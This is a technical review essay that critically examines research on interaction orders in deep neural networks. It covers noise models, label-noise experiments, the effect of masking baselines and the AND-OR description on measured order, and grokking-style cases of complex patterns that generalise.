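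If the weight in the denominator were instead fixed at its final value, the penalty would remain, but it would depend on an interaction's strength as much as on its order. A single variable with a final effect of 0.1 would have a trigger variance of 200s², so it would be penalized more than a set of seven variables with a final effect of 1, which would have a variance of 128s².

Noise in the input gives the assumption better support. In the product formula from earlier, the disturbance grows with the size of the effect, so the trigger's own noise doesn't depend on the weight. Ren and colleagues cite experiments with input noise in which the variance rose exponentially with order. But under the product formula, the variance roughly doubles with each order only when the noise in each variable is about as large as the variable's distance from its masked value. When the noise is weak, the variance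 grows almost linearly. In the regression model, the variance doubles with each order however small s² becomes.

The model also adds noise to triggers that are off. When one patch of a six-patch set is masked, the interaction should contribute nothing to the output, yet its noisy trigger still disturbs the prediction. If noise affected a trigger only when all its variables were visible, it would affect an interaction in one in 2^|T| masked versions. This factor would cancel the 2^|T| in the variance and leave the same penalty, s², at every order. In the first two-variable example at s² = 1, the fitted effects would be 0.41 for each single variable and 0.36 for the pair, a ratio of 1.15 instead of 2.27. Most of the difference between orders would disappear, though low orders would keep some advantage because their triggers are on more often.

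Finally, the model assumes that the noise terms are independent. But overlapping sets share many of the same outputs, so nearly all the noise cancels when one sums the effects. The model therefore counts errors against the network that would mostly never reach its output.

Noise may still delay high-order interactions in real networks. The Bayesian networks described earlier, whose weights carry random noise, had weaker high-order interactions. But the doubling penalty is an assumption about how noise enters a network, and the law for noisy outputs doesn't imply it.

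### Falling noise and the first phase

Ren and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the noise falls. A network's initial weights are random, so one can view training as gradually removing that randomness. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a small part of a large network, with its original starting weights, could learn the task about as well as the whole. They take this to mean that training suppresses most noisy weights and keeps a few meaningful ones. Neither reason establishes how fast the noise should fall or whether it falls steadily.

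It's also unclear what the noise corresponds to in an ordinary network, because the weights have definite values at any moment. It may be the jitter in the weights from step to step, which comes from training on small random batches of examples. Many training schedules reduce this jitter by lowering the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, but Ren and colleagues kept theirs at 0.01 throughout. The jitter may still shrink as the errors get smaller, which one could check by comparing a network's outputs on masked inputs at neighbouring steps.

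Ren and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix on limitations that they don't know exactly how s² relates to the training process, though they expect that it doesn't fall linearly with the number of epochs.

Ren and colleagues give much less mathematics for the first phase than for the second. They describe the first phase as the convergence of random initial interactions towards the best weights under strong noise, which are mostly of low order. This describes where the phase ends, but they have no equation for how the weights get there or how long it takes. Their account also depends on the weights settling quickly, while the noise is still strong. If the noise fell just as fast, high-order interactions could begin to grow before low-order ones dominated, and there might be no separate first phase. The spindle-shaped profile at the start comes from a separate calculation in the earlier paper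 by Zhang, Lin and colleagues.

The same appendices discuss why the phases differ in length between network designs, even though the theory doesn't include the design. Their explanation is that the design influences the finished network, and so affects the prediction through w*. This is consistent, but nobody can use the model to forecast a training run, because using it requires finishing the run, extracting its interactions and then working backwards.

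Another problem is treating w* as a fixed goal. Ren and colleagues justify this on the grounds that different networks trained for the same task usually learn similar interactions. That is reasonable for low orders, but at order six, two networks trained on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet shared only about a third of their salient effect. For many of the interactions that appear in the second phase, the goal may not be fixed until training is nearly complete.

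### Late interactions and overfitted interactions

If we assume the final effects, the falling noise and the doubling penalty, the model explains why low-order interactions appear before high-order ones, but not why high-order interactions would generalise worse. The regression includes no test samples or loss gap. It fits the outputs of a fully trained network on masked versions of one input, and Ren and colleagues note that those outputs probably include overfitted patterns.

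The model predicts the same course of training for two networks that finish with exactly the same interaction effects on a photograph. One network might have learned its six-patch interaction from thousands of correctly labelled birds and the other by memorising a few wrong labels, but the model predicts that the interaction arrives late in both.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless present their theory as a mechanism for how generalisation changes during training. The link between the theory and generalisation comes from the earlier transfer experiments. If those experiments overstate the difference between orders, the regression can't correct the error.

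The theory would make predictions about new data if the noise in a trigger represented the natural variation between photographs of the same kind of bird. The weights with the smallest average error under that noise would then be the best ones for new photographs, and a network that later learned stronger high-order effects would do worse on those photographs. But this variation doesn't disappear as training continues, whereas the noise in Ren and colleagues' model has to fall for the second phase to happen.

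## What label noise and hard samples add to a network's interactions

The regression model has no loss gap, so it can't connect high-order interactions with overfitting. A more direct approach is to make a network overfit on purpose and see how its interactions change. Researchers usually do this with label noise, giving some training samples wrong labels. If a photograph of a horse is labelled "ship", the other photographs don't help the network predict that label, so it has to memorise the photograph. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) describes how networks usually learn useful patterns early and fit the wrong labels later.

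### Networks with more and fewer wrong labels

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the training labels wrong. They assumed that more wrong labels meant more overfitting. For each network, they averaged the size of the interaction effects at each order over the training samples, then divided by the average distance between the network's outputs on the full input and on the fully masked input. The networks with more wrong labels usually had stronger high-order interactions.

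This average is per set, whereas the later papers add up all the effects of an order. The large number of medium-order sets therefore can't produce the result, but the amplification of small irregularities still can. Suppose the outputs on masked images have independent errors of 0.01, and memorising doubles them to 0.02. The error in a single patch's effect rises from 0.014 to 0.028, which is negligible next to a real effect of 1. At order eight, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.32. The high-order effects would then come from memorising, even though the network hadn't learned any pattern of eight patches.

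The average also seems to mix correctly and incorrectly labelled samples. If high-order strength is 1 on correctly labelled samples and 4 on incorrectly labelled ones, a network trained with 30% wrong labels averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. The average is almost double what it would be with no wrong labels, although the strength on correctly labelled samples is still 1.

Zhou and colleagues also compared how quickly networks learn interactions. After each epoch, they used the Jaccard similarity to compare the interaction effects on each sample with those at the end of training. In networks with fewer wrong labels, the effects of single variables usually approached their final values sooner. The researchers conclude that these networks learn low-order interactions faster.

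But early similarity can also be low because the effects changed a lot later. Until a network can distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, its best prediction under 30% label noise gives the true class a probability of 0.7, or log-odds of 0.85. Once it has memorised the training labels, the probability can reach 0.99, or log-odds of 4.6. If the single-patch effects grow in the same proportion, the early effects have a similarity of 0.18 to the final ones. A network trained without wrong labels might already be at 0.95 in the same epoch, which gives a similarity of 0.64. The two similarities could therefore differ even if both networks found the same useful patches at the same time.

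### Mislabelled images and other hard images

Zhang, Lin and colleagues avoided the mixing problem by comparing two groups of samples within the same network. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a few wrong labels, then measured interactions on 100 mislabelled samples and 100 original ones. The networks used much higher-order interactions to classify the mislabelled samples than the original ones.

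The paper gives the share of wrong labels as 0.17%, but the procedure in its appendix produces a larger share. For each class, the researchers used a trained network to find the 100 training images with the lowest confidence, and changed their labels to the second-best class. With ten classes, that makes 1,000 images, or about 1.7% of MNIST and 2% of CIFAR-10. The paper may have misplaced the decimal point, since 0.17% of MNIST is only about 100 images. The networks listed for the experiment also differ between the main text and the appendix.

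The choice of which images to mislabel matters more than the exact share, because an image on which a trained network has low confidence is probably unusual or ambiguous, such as a 4 with an almost closed top. The network might need high-order interactions to fit such an image even with its correct label. The mislabelled images therefore differ from the others in both difficulty and labelling. A third group of equally uncertain images that kept their labels would separate the two effects.

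The second-best class also depends on what the image looks like. If many 4s that look like 9s are now labelled 9, a network can partly learn this as a rule about ambiguous strokes. Random labels would make a cleaner test because they force a network to memorise.

There is still a simple reason why memorising would raise the order. Suppose an ordinary 4 is mislabelled as a 9, and each of its ten patches alone lowers the log-odds of 9 by 0.5, for a total of −5. The network can't reverse these effects, because thousands of correctly labelled 4s contain similar strokes. To reach log-odds of +3 on this image, it has to add 8 from patterns that distinguish the image from the other 4s, and those patterns will usually involve many patches at once. But if the image has a smudge that appears on no other image, the network can memorise the label from one patch.

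An image's difficulty doesn't fully determine the order of its interactions, which also depends on the network. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trace the confusing samples, those whose interactions have a high average order, to the random parameters in a network's early layers.

### Splitting a profile into two curves

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Lei Cheng and colleagues, also February 2025) proposes that generalisable interactions have a decay-shaped distribution, strongest at order one, while non-generalisable interactions have a spindle-shaped one. On this account, very high orders are weak in both groups, and the sign of overfitting is a hump at medium orders, made up of positive and negative effects that largely cancel. This revises the simpler view that interactions that fail on new data just become more common as order rises, which would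 make the highest orders the best sign of overfitting.

To find the two groups in a real network, they fit two curves to its profile. The spindle curve gives the strength at order m as

β · Γ(αn + 1) / (Γ(m + 1) · Γ(αn − m + 1))

where n is the number of variables and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The formula is the number of sets of size m that one can choose from αn variables, multiplied by β. With ten variables and α = 1, it follows the counts 10, 45, 120, 210 and 252 up to a peak at order five. With α = 0.6 it follows the counts for six variables, which peak at order three and reach zero after order six. The idea behind α is that in a trained network, not all variables interact with each other.

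The decay curve comes from the regression model of the previous section. It is computed by shrinking the interactions of the fully trained, probably overfitted network as the model predicts for noise of level δ, adding up the results at each order and multiplying these sums by γ. A computer then searches for the values of α, β, δ and γ that make the sum of the two curves match the measured strengths as closely as possible, treating positive and negative effects separately.

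The sum fitted the measured profiles with small errors. But the fit uses only the strength at each order, so it doesn't test whether any interaction transfers or account for the loss gap. The curves are called generalisable and non-generalisable on the basis of the hypothesis.

The decay curve, which is meant to represent generalisable interactions, may also contain much of the hump, because overfitted interactions of medium order could remain after the shrinking. Cheng and colleagues report keeping δ at or below 0.001. If δ is the noise variance s² of the regression model, a lone interaction keeps 94% of its effect at order three and 49% at order five. If δ is the standard deviation, it keeps more than 99% even at order five.

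The transfer test of He and colleagues could be used to check the labels. Zhang, Ren and Lou have since plotted, for each order, the interaction strength that fails to transfer in a VGG-16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. If the hypothesis is right, this strength should follow a spindle curve, while the strength that does transfer should decay. With α = 1, the spindle curve has 21 times as much strength at order six as at order one.

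Even then, the split would apply only to totals, not to individual interactions, as Cheng and colleagues concede. If the strength at order three is 10 and the fit assigns 6 to the decay curve and 4 to the spindle, we still can't tell which interactions belong to the 4.

### Adding noise to weights and images

Cheng and colleagues also tried to create non-generalisable interactions directly. They took three trained networks (ResNet-20 on MNIST, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 on the bird photographs) and did the following:

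1. Compute the interactions on a set of images.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the network's weights, or leave the weights alone and add an adversarial perturbation to the images.
3. Recompute the interactions and subtract one list of effects from the other.
4. Add up the differences at each order, keeping positive and negative ones apart.

The differences formed a spindle in every case, and the spindle grew as the noise increased. When the researchers fitted the two curves to the disturbed networks, the spindle curve grew while the decay curve hardly changed.

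This is a fair test of the fitting method, which recovered a spindle that the experimenters had put there, but it is poor evidence about overfitting. Random changes of equal size in every effect form a spindle, as in an untrained network, because there are more sets of middle order than of low or high order. Any disturbance that scatters changes over all the sets would therefore give much the same result.

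Noise in the weights doesn't produce overfitting in the usual sense either. It raises both training and test loss, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily widen. The image perturbation has a different problem, because the printed formula moves each image in the direction that raises v, which the paper defines as the log-odds of the true class. That would make the network more confident in the right answer. Perhaps v stands for the loss here, which would give the usual adversarial attack.

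An overfitted interaction helps on very few training samples, perhaps only one. Cheng and colleagues justify using noise by arguing that learning such an interaction also causes many meaningless, noise-like activations on all the other samples. On this view, a hump on a test image is a side effect of memorising other images. This is plausible, and it would explain how a few wrong labels could change a network's profile on new images. But the researchers assume it in their experiments, since they add the noise themselves instead of producing it by having a network memorise samples.

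A direct test would be to train two networks from the same random start, one with correct labels and one with 1% wrong labels, and subtract one network's interaction effects from the other's on the same test images. Zhou and colleagues' networks would suit this test, but their published comparison uses training samples.

### How normalisation shapes the hump

The other evidence for the spindle shape comes from ordinary training runs. Cheng and colleagues trained VGG-11, VGG-16, AlexNet and BERT-Medium, and measured each network's profile at the epoch when the loss gap began to widen and again later. They took the absolute difference at each order as the distribution of newly learned interactions. This distribution was spindle-shaped in every network.

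Before subtracting, they divided each profile by its own total strength at order one. The order-one total is therefore always 1 in both profiles, and only the balance between its positive and negative parts can change. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect.

| | Order one | Order five |
|---|---|---|
| Strength when the gap begins to widen | 10 | 1 |
| Strength later in training | 20 | 6 |
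| Increase | 10 | 5 |
| Increase after dividing by order-one strength | 0 | 0.2 |

This network gains twice as much strength at order one as at order five, but after the division only the gain at order five remains. Order ten usually has little strength too, because it has only one possible set, so the measured change has to peak somewhere in between, and a gain that decays with order would look like a spindle.

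Taking the absolute difference causes a smaller problem, because strength that a network loses also counts as newly learned.

The change in the normalised profiles shows that medium-order interactions grow relative to order-one interactions in the second phase. But these plots can't show that a network learns few new low-order interactions, which is the part of the hypothesis that differs from a general rise in complexity. Subtracting the raw effects, or dividing both profiles by the same constant, would show whether it does.

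BERT-Medium fits the pattern except at the start of training, when its interactions are mostly of very low order instead of forming a spindle. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its earlier training on a large text collection had already given it low-order interactions.

### Cancelling effects as a second sign

In 2024, Zhang, Lin and colleagues had already proposed cancellation, alongside order, as a sign of poor generalisation. They suspect that a network will generalise poorly on a sample if its positive and negative interactions there almost offset each other. Cancellation is appealing as a sign because it could distinguish two networks with equally complex interactions. For example, most sixth-order effects might support the true class in one network, while half support it and half oppose it in the other, as one would expect from noise.

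The fitted curves can't test this idea because the spindle curve uses the same α and β for positive and negative effects. The two therefore always cancel completely in that curve, and any surplus of positive effects has to go into the decay curve or the error.

In their 2026 work on sparsity, Zhang, Ren and Lou measured cancellation as the share of the total strength that remains after effects of the same order offset each other. This share was above 0.1 for over 96.6% of samples in language models and over 86.9% in image networks, so strong cancellation was fairly uncommon, though not rare in images. They didn't compare cancellation with the loss gap.

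Such a comparison would have to allow for the number of interactions. When ten effects of equal size have random signs, about 25% of their total strength remains after cancellation on average, while with 40 effects about 13% remains. A sample with many interactions will therefore show more cancellation even if the signs are equally random. The average for image networks was 0.247, which is what ten equal effects with random signs at each order would give. Real effects differ in size and number, so this may be a coincidence, but it shows that the raw coefficient is hard to interpret without a baseline.

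Interactions of the same order can also cancel for reasons other than overfitting. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, some patches raise the score for "dog" and others lower it. Their effects offset each other at order one because the image contains conflicting evidence.

This sign of overfitting can also miss memorisation entirely. In the example of the 4 labelled 9, the single patches contribute −5 and the memorised patterns +8. If those patterns are all positive, nothing cancels within any order and 100% remains after cancellation, even though the low and high orders conflict. A measure that compares signs across orders might detect wrong labels better than one that works within each order.

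### Overfitting without wrong labels

If memorising raises the order of a network's interactions, as the label-noise experiments suggest, a network that has memorised many samples should have more high-order interactions. But having many high-order interactions doesn't show that a network has memorised anything. For example, to recognise a bird species that differs from its relatives only in its combination of beak, wing and leg colour, a network would need an interaction of order three or more, even if every label were correct.

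Most ordinary overfitting also differs from fitting wrong labels. A network with too few training images may rely on a pattern that happens to hold among them, such as a watermark on the horse photographs. Low-order patterns lead to the right answer on those images. Unlike a network fitting a mislabelled 4, this one has no strong effects to overcome, so there's less reason to expect the order of its interactions to rise.

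The rise also occurs without added label noise. Ren et al. and Cheng et al. saw it on Tiny-ImageNet and the film reviews, where they mention no wrong labels, and so did Zhang, Ren and Lou on Tiny-ImageNet. In Zhang, Ren and Lou's transfer experiment, more than half of the effect did not appear in the second network. Wrong labels are therefore not necessary for a network to have many interactions that don't transfer, though some may have failed to transfer because of differences between training runs.

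*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also provides evidence, by comparing normal networks with networks deliberately pushed towards low, medium or high orders. On one dataset, the high-order networks reached a training loss near zero while their validation loss (the loss on held-out data) rose sharply. The low-order networks had almost the same training and validation loss, but fitted the training data less well. The same pattern appeared across several network designs and datasets. This suggests that a preference for high orders can cause overfitting, but a network that overfits for another reason, such as a shortage of data, might still do so through simple patterns.

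These studies don't include a test of ordinary overfitting to match Zhou and colleagues' five levels of label noise. One could train the same network on 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 correctly labelled images, stop each run at the same training loss, and measure interactions on the same new images. The smaller training sets should give wider gaps between training and test loss. If they also gave more medium-order effects that cancel each other, the spindle would be a sign of ordinary overfitting too. If the extra effects that failed to transfer were mostly of order one or two, the spindle would be a sign of memorised exceptions and would miss a common kind of overfitting.

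## How variables, masks and the AND-OR split change the measured order

The orders of a network's effects depend on how a researcher describes the network's input-output behaviour, and two exact descriptions of the same network can have quite different orders. The experiments so far nevertheless sort effects by order as if order were a fixed property of the network, like its number of layers.

### One function in three descriptions

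A function of three variables that returns 1 if at least one of them is visible and 0 if all are masked has a single OR interaction, of order three. The same function written with AND interactions has an effect of +1 for each variable, −1 for each pair to undo the double counting, and +1 for the triple. The total strength at orders one, two and three is then 3, 3 and 1. Similarly, an AND of three variables can be written as one AND effect or seven OR effects.

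The parity function of three variables returns 1 when an odd number of them is visible and 0 otherwise. Its AND effects are +1 for each variable, −2 for each pair and +4 for the triple. The Walsh-Hadamard transform, whose coefficients are also called Fourier terms, represents the same function with a constant and one other term, the product of all three variables.

The table gives the average order of each function, weighted by strength.

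| The function returns 1 when | AND effects | OR effects | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three variables are visible | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| at least one is visible | 1.7 | 3 | 1.7 |
| an odd number is visible | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3 |

Each function is the most complex of the three in one of the columns.

The differences grow with the number of variables. "At least one of ten is visible" can be written as one OR interaction or as 1,023 AND effects of equal size. Ten of these effects have order one, 252 have order five and one has order ten. This distribution has the spindle shape that Cheng and colleagues associate with overfitting. A trained network may well contain something similar, since any one of several patches can be enough to recognise a bird.

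The choice between AND and OR terms also matters for the older sparsity proof, which assumes that interactions above some order M have no effect. The function above breaks this assumption when described in AND terms, because its AND effect at order ten is as large as any other. Ren and colleagues extend the proof to OR interactions by swapping the visible and masked states of every variable. The extended proof therefore also assumes that high-order OR interactions have no effect.

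### How the split chooses between orders

The search for the AND-OR split favours the smallest total of absolute effects. For "at least one of three variables is visible", that total is 7 using AND and 1 using OR, so the search should choose OR.

But this criterion doesn't always settle the order. Suppose two variables each add 1 to the output. The obvious description has two effects of order one. An AND and an OR interaction between the two variables describe the same function equally well:

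| Visible variables | AND interaction | OR interaction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both descriptions have a total of 2, so the criterion doesn't favour either order one or order two. Ten variables that each add 1 can be paired to give five AND and five OR interactions of order two, with the same total as ten single effects. The result then depends on where the search starts and on the small adjustments it makes to the outputs. Such ties may partly explain why Chen and colleagues got such different lists of interactions when they analysed the same sentence twice.

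If the search picks single effects for one network and pairs for another, the two networks will seem to share nothing even if they are identical. But this would reduce the measured transfer at orders one and two, so it's unlikely to have caused the reported decline at higher orders.

### Which pieces count as variables

An AND of four pixels has order four. If we group the pixels into pairs and mask each pair together, it has order two, and if we mask all four together as one patch, it has order one. The order falls only when pixels in the AND share a group, so it stays at four if each is grouped with an unrelated pixel instead.

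For images, Zhang, Ren and Lou count interactions between one set of variables and check their theory's conditions on the average output with another. To extract interactions, they mask only the ten most active of the 25 blocks in a feature map. To check the conditions, they mask blocks across the whole map. Masking all 25 blocks separately would produce more than 33 million masked versions, so they join neighbouring blocks into twelve pairs and leave one block single, which makes 13 variables.

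Selecting only some of the patches has a larger effect on the order. Several of the image studies pick ten patches at random from the central 36 of an 8 × 8 grid and never mask the other 54. A pattern that uses one of those 54 patches looks smaller than it is. In the simplest case, if patch i always stays visible, the measured effect of a set S is

I(S) + I(S with i added)

If a pattern needs six patches and the selection includes only two of them, the pattern appears as an interaction of order two. This follows from a property of AND interactions that Ren and colleagues list.

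Suppose the network has an AND pattern of six patches, all in the central region. A random selection of ten patches from that region misses all six about 12% of the time. The pattern is measured as order one, two or three about 84% of the time, and as order four or more only about 4% of the time. It is measured at its correct order of six in about one in 9,000 selections.

The low orders in these studies may therefore contain much of the strength of large patterns. This doesn't explain why low orders transfer better, because mixing large patterns with small ones should make the orders more alike. But it does mean that the finding "order one transfers well" applies to one selected patch in front of a mostly intact image, and the network may be combining that patch with many others.

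### Log-odds and probabilities

The choice of output can create an interaction or remove it. Suppose the log-odds of the true class are −4 when two variables are masked, and each variable adds 2. The variables don't interact in log-odds. In probabilities, they do:

| Visible variables | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0.018 |
| one | −2 | 0.119 |
| both | 0 | 0.500 |

The pair's effect on the probability is 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28, almost three times the effect of either variable alone.

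The output scale can also affect whether an interaction transfers between images. If the rest of another image gave stronger evidence, so that the log-odds started at 0 instead of −4, the same two variables would have an interaction of −0.28 in probability. The interaction would fail a transfer test even though the network used the two variables in the same way on both images.

Log-odds are a reasonable choice because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Ren and colleagues use them but mention that one could also use the loss or the network's raw score for the true class. The raw score would remove the interaction in the earlier three-class example, where two patches each supported a different wrong class. The true class always had a score of 0 in that example, so neither patch would have any effect.

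### What a mask leaves behind

The definition of an AND interaction assumes that masking a variable removes all of its information. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when some information remains. If a mask only blurs a bird's forehead, for instance, part of the effect of "forehead, eyes and beak" remains, and the formula assigns that part to the lower-order interaction "eyes and beak".

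Suppose a pattern of six patches adds 1 to the output, and masking a patch leaves 20% of its signal. With k patches masked, the pattern then still contributes 0.2^k instead of nothing. The AND formula spreads the pattern over the orders as follows:

| Order | Share of the pattern's strength |
|---|---|
| 6 | 26% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 3 or lower | 10% |

If masking left half of the signal, the average order would be about three. A weak mask therefore makes a network look simpler.

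A mask can also overshoot the baseline value that removes a variable's effect. Ren, Zhou and colleagues use the function w(p − 2)(q − 3) with the input p = 3 and q = 4, for which the output is w. The correct baseline values are 2 for p and 3 for q, since setting either variable to its baseline makes the product zero. They give a single interaction of order two with an effect of w. If the baseline is 1 for both variables, the output with everything masked is 2w, the single effects are −4w and −3w, and the pair's effect is 6w. These still add up to w, but the single interaction has been replaced by several large effects that mostly offset each other.

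They prove a general rule for functions of this kind. For example, if three variables in an order-six interaction have wrong baseline values, the formula returns eight effects instead of one: one of order three, three of order four, three of order five and one of order six.

To compare masks on real images, the researchers masked random cells of an 8 × 8 grid on 20 MNIST images and 20 CIFAR-10 images. They added up the interaction strength in the masked images, subtracted the strength in white noise, and divided the result by the strength in the original images. A lower ratio means the mask removes more of the old effects and creates fewer new ones.

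| Mask | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values modelled on the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

On MNIST, masking with zeros left more interaction strength than the original images had. Masking with the average value worked much better there but was the worst choice on CIFAR-10, so no simple baseline is reliable for every dataset.

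The learned baseline did best on both. The researchers found it by searching for baseline values that make low-order effects small, because they regard many such effects as the remains of badly masked high-order patterns. The later papers on overfitting instead treat low-order effects as the part of the network that generalises. Both views could be right for different effects, but measuring order with baselines learned this way would tend to reduce the measured strength of low-order effects.

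The papers on overfitting mostly use simpler masks. Zhou and colleagues use average values, while Ren and colleagues set patches to zero in an early layer and replace words with BERT's mask token. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* gives the image baseline as the average colour in its main text but as zero in an early layer in its appendix.

Masked inputs can also be unlike anything in the training data. Ren, Zhou and colleagues note that several black patches in a row may look like a black line, which the network could react to as a new pattern. They judge a mask by whether the network reacts to it, so they don't think an odd-looking mask is necessarily bad. But training on whole photographs does little to determine how a network responds to heavily masked ones, so two networks could agree on every real photograph and still have different interactions.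 Low-order interactions can be affected too, because an AND effect of order one compares the network's output when all the variables are masked with its output when only one is visible.

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) notes that other methods that remove parts of the input have the same problem. Many of them compute Shapley values, which divide the effect of each interaction equally among its variables. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a compact approximation to a network that classifies small graphs, then compares the Shapley values from the approximation with the exact ones. For single variables, the similarity was at least 0.976 with all three baselines tested, where 1 is perfect agreement. For pairs, it was about 0.87 when the baseline was zero or the average, but 0.72 when every masked feature was set to one.

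This experiment measured how well the approximation works under each baseline, not whether different baselines give the same interactions. The good result for single variables also doesn't carry over to interactions of order one, because a variable's Shapley value includes a share of every interaction it belongs to. For example, a sixth-order interaction contributes a sixth of its size to each of its six variables.

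### When order means something else

Some papers use "order" for a different quantity. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* measures how much two variables add together in a context of m other visible variables, and defines the order as m.

The joint effect of a pair of variables is the sum of all the AND interactions that contain both variables and whose other variables are all in the context. Suppose a network with ten variables has a single AND interaction, of order six. Any two variables in that interaction have a joint effect only when the other four are all in the context, and the chance of this depends on m.

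| Visible context variables | Chance that the pair has an effect |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 21% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 8 | 100% |

The interaction has medium order by one definition but is strongest at the highest order by the other. Zhou and colleagues mention this difference when they compare their results with earlier work on the bottleneck. That work found that networks have trouble with medium-order interactions, while Zhou and colleagues found that most salient interactions have medium order. They say the results are compatible because they concern different types of interaction.

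In the earlier finding, networks pushed towards high orders had a wide gap between training and test loss. That finding is therefore about pairs that depend on a large context. It fits the claim that complex patterns overfit, but we can't compare its orders directly with those in the transfer results for AND and OR interactions.

### Counting interactions or adding up their strength

Zhou and colleagues plotted the number of salient interactions at each order, and most were at medium orders. The later papers plot the total strength of interactions at each order, and at the end of the first training phase most of it is at low orders. Both results can hold for the same network, because number and total strength are different measures and the papers use different thresholds.

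Suppose a network has four first-order effects, each of size 2, and twenty fifth-order effects, each of size 0.15. Half of the fifth-order effects are positive and half are negative, so they cancel, and the outputs on the full and the fully masked input differ by 8.

| Rule for the threshold | Threshold | Salient at order one | Salient at order five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the largest effect | 0.10 | 4 | 20 |
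| 2% of the output difference | 0.16 | 4 | 0 |
| 3% of the output difference | 0.24 | 4 | 0 |

Under the first rule, which Zhou and colleagues use, five of the six salient interactions have order five. Under the other two rules, which the later papers use, the network has no high-order interactions. Even without a threshold, total strength is 8 at order one and 3 at order five, so a plot of strength peaks at order one while a plot of counts peaks at order five.

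The studies differ in two other ways that could matter. Zhou and colleagues use only AND interactions, so a single OR among many variables would add many medium-order effects to their count. They also measured trained networks, whereas the later papers found low-order profiles partway through training, before higher-order interactions return.

### Whether low orders still transfer better

The decline in transfer has appeared under several combinations of these choices.

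| Study | Interactions | Image variables | Mask | Test of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | AND | patches | average value | training against test samples |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | AND and OR | ten random patches | average value | training against test samples |
| Cheng and colleagues | AND and OR | ten random patches | zero in an early layer | training against test samples |
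| Zhang, Ren and Lou | AND and OR | ten most active blocks | fixed vector in an early layer | second network |

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (September 2026) reports similar evidence from pruning, which removes some of a network's parameters to make it smaller. The researchers trained a reference network on the test samples and found that the interactions it shared with the original network were mostly of low order. Light pruning left these shared interactions and the network's performance intact, while heavy pruning damaged both. However, if most of a network's interactions are of low order, most of the shared ones will be too, even if every order transfers equally well. Testing whether low-order interactions transfer better requires comparing the share that transfers at each order.

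Reassuringly, the decline doesn't depend on using only AND interactions or on one particular mask. But the studies change several things at once, and most of them use log-odds and about ten variables. Nobody seems to have repeated the transfer test on the same networks while changing one choice at a time. The problems described earlier, such as chance matches and the greater noise in high-order effects, could also produce a decline in all four studies.

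Zhang, Ren and Lou wrote in August 2026 that AND-OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of what a network has learned, and that their method projects the network's patterns onto the space of interactions. They regard the result as a concise and intuitive view of the network that isn't fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

This is a good defence of using interactions to explain a network's output, since an explanation can be useful without being the only one. It gives less support to the claim about overfitting, which compares one order with another. If a pattern has order six in one description and order two in another, the claim that high-order patterns overfit needs to hold in both, or researchers need to give a reason for preferring one.

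Much of this could be tested without running the networks again. The 1,024 outputs for an image with ten variables are enough to compute the AND effects, the OR effects, the fitted split and the Fourier terms, in log-odds or in probabilities. They also include the 32 outputs needed if the ten variables are grouped into five pairs. Ren and colleagues report that computing all the interactions on one sample takes 35 to 40 seconds, so a first pass over 200 images and two networks would take about four hours. The Fourier terms would be the most informative, because independent noise in the outputs affects Fourier terms of every order equally. Changing the mask or the selection of patches would require running the networks again, but not retraining them.

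## Complex patterns that generalise and simple ones that fail

Researchers outside the interaction literature have found networks that learned a rule with several variables and did well on new data, and networks that relied on single variables and did badly. Both are exceptions to the idea that high order reliably signals overfitting. The researchers mostly used artificial tasks with a known rule, so it is clear which interactions a network should learn.

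### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters to divide numbers modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 as the hours on a clock wrap round after 12. Each example was an equation made up of two numbers and their quotient, and the network received the numbers as unrelated symbols. The researchers trained it on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the rest.

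Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half of the equations stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only after almost a million steps. The loss on that half rose for most of the delay before it fell. At step 10,000, the network would have looked like a textbook case of overfitting. The researchers call the late improvement grokking.

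The useful pattern here is an interaction between the two numbers in the equation, so its order is only two. If the divisor is 5, for example, every quotient is equally likely until the dividend is also given.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) used a parity function of three variables. Each input was a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the label was the product of three of them. Without all three values, the label can't be predicted better than chance.

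A network with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 random strings out of about a trillion possible ones, reached 100% training accuracy while its test accuracy stayed near 50%. Test accuracy later jumped to 100%, and at the same moment the number of neurons needed to reproduce the network's predictions fell to six or eight, depending on the run. A parity of four variables gave similar results.

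The 1,000 strings are far more than enough to identify the rule. There are 9,880 ways to choose three of the 40 values, and a wrong choice agrees with each label only half the time. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits them all is about one in 100,000. Further training on the same examples helps because the difficulty is in finding the rule, not in a shortage of data.

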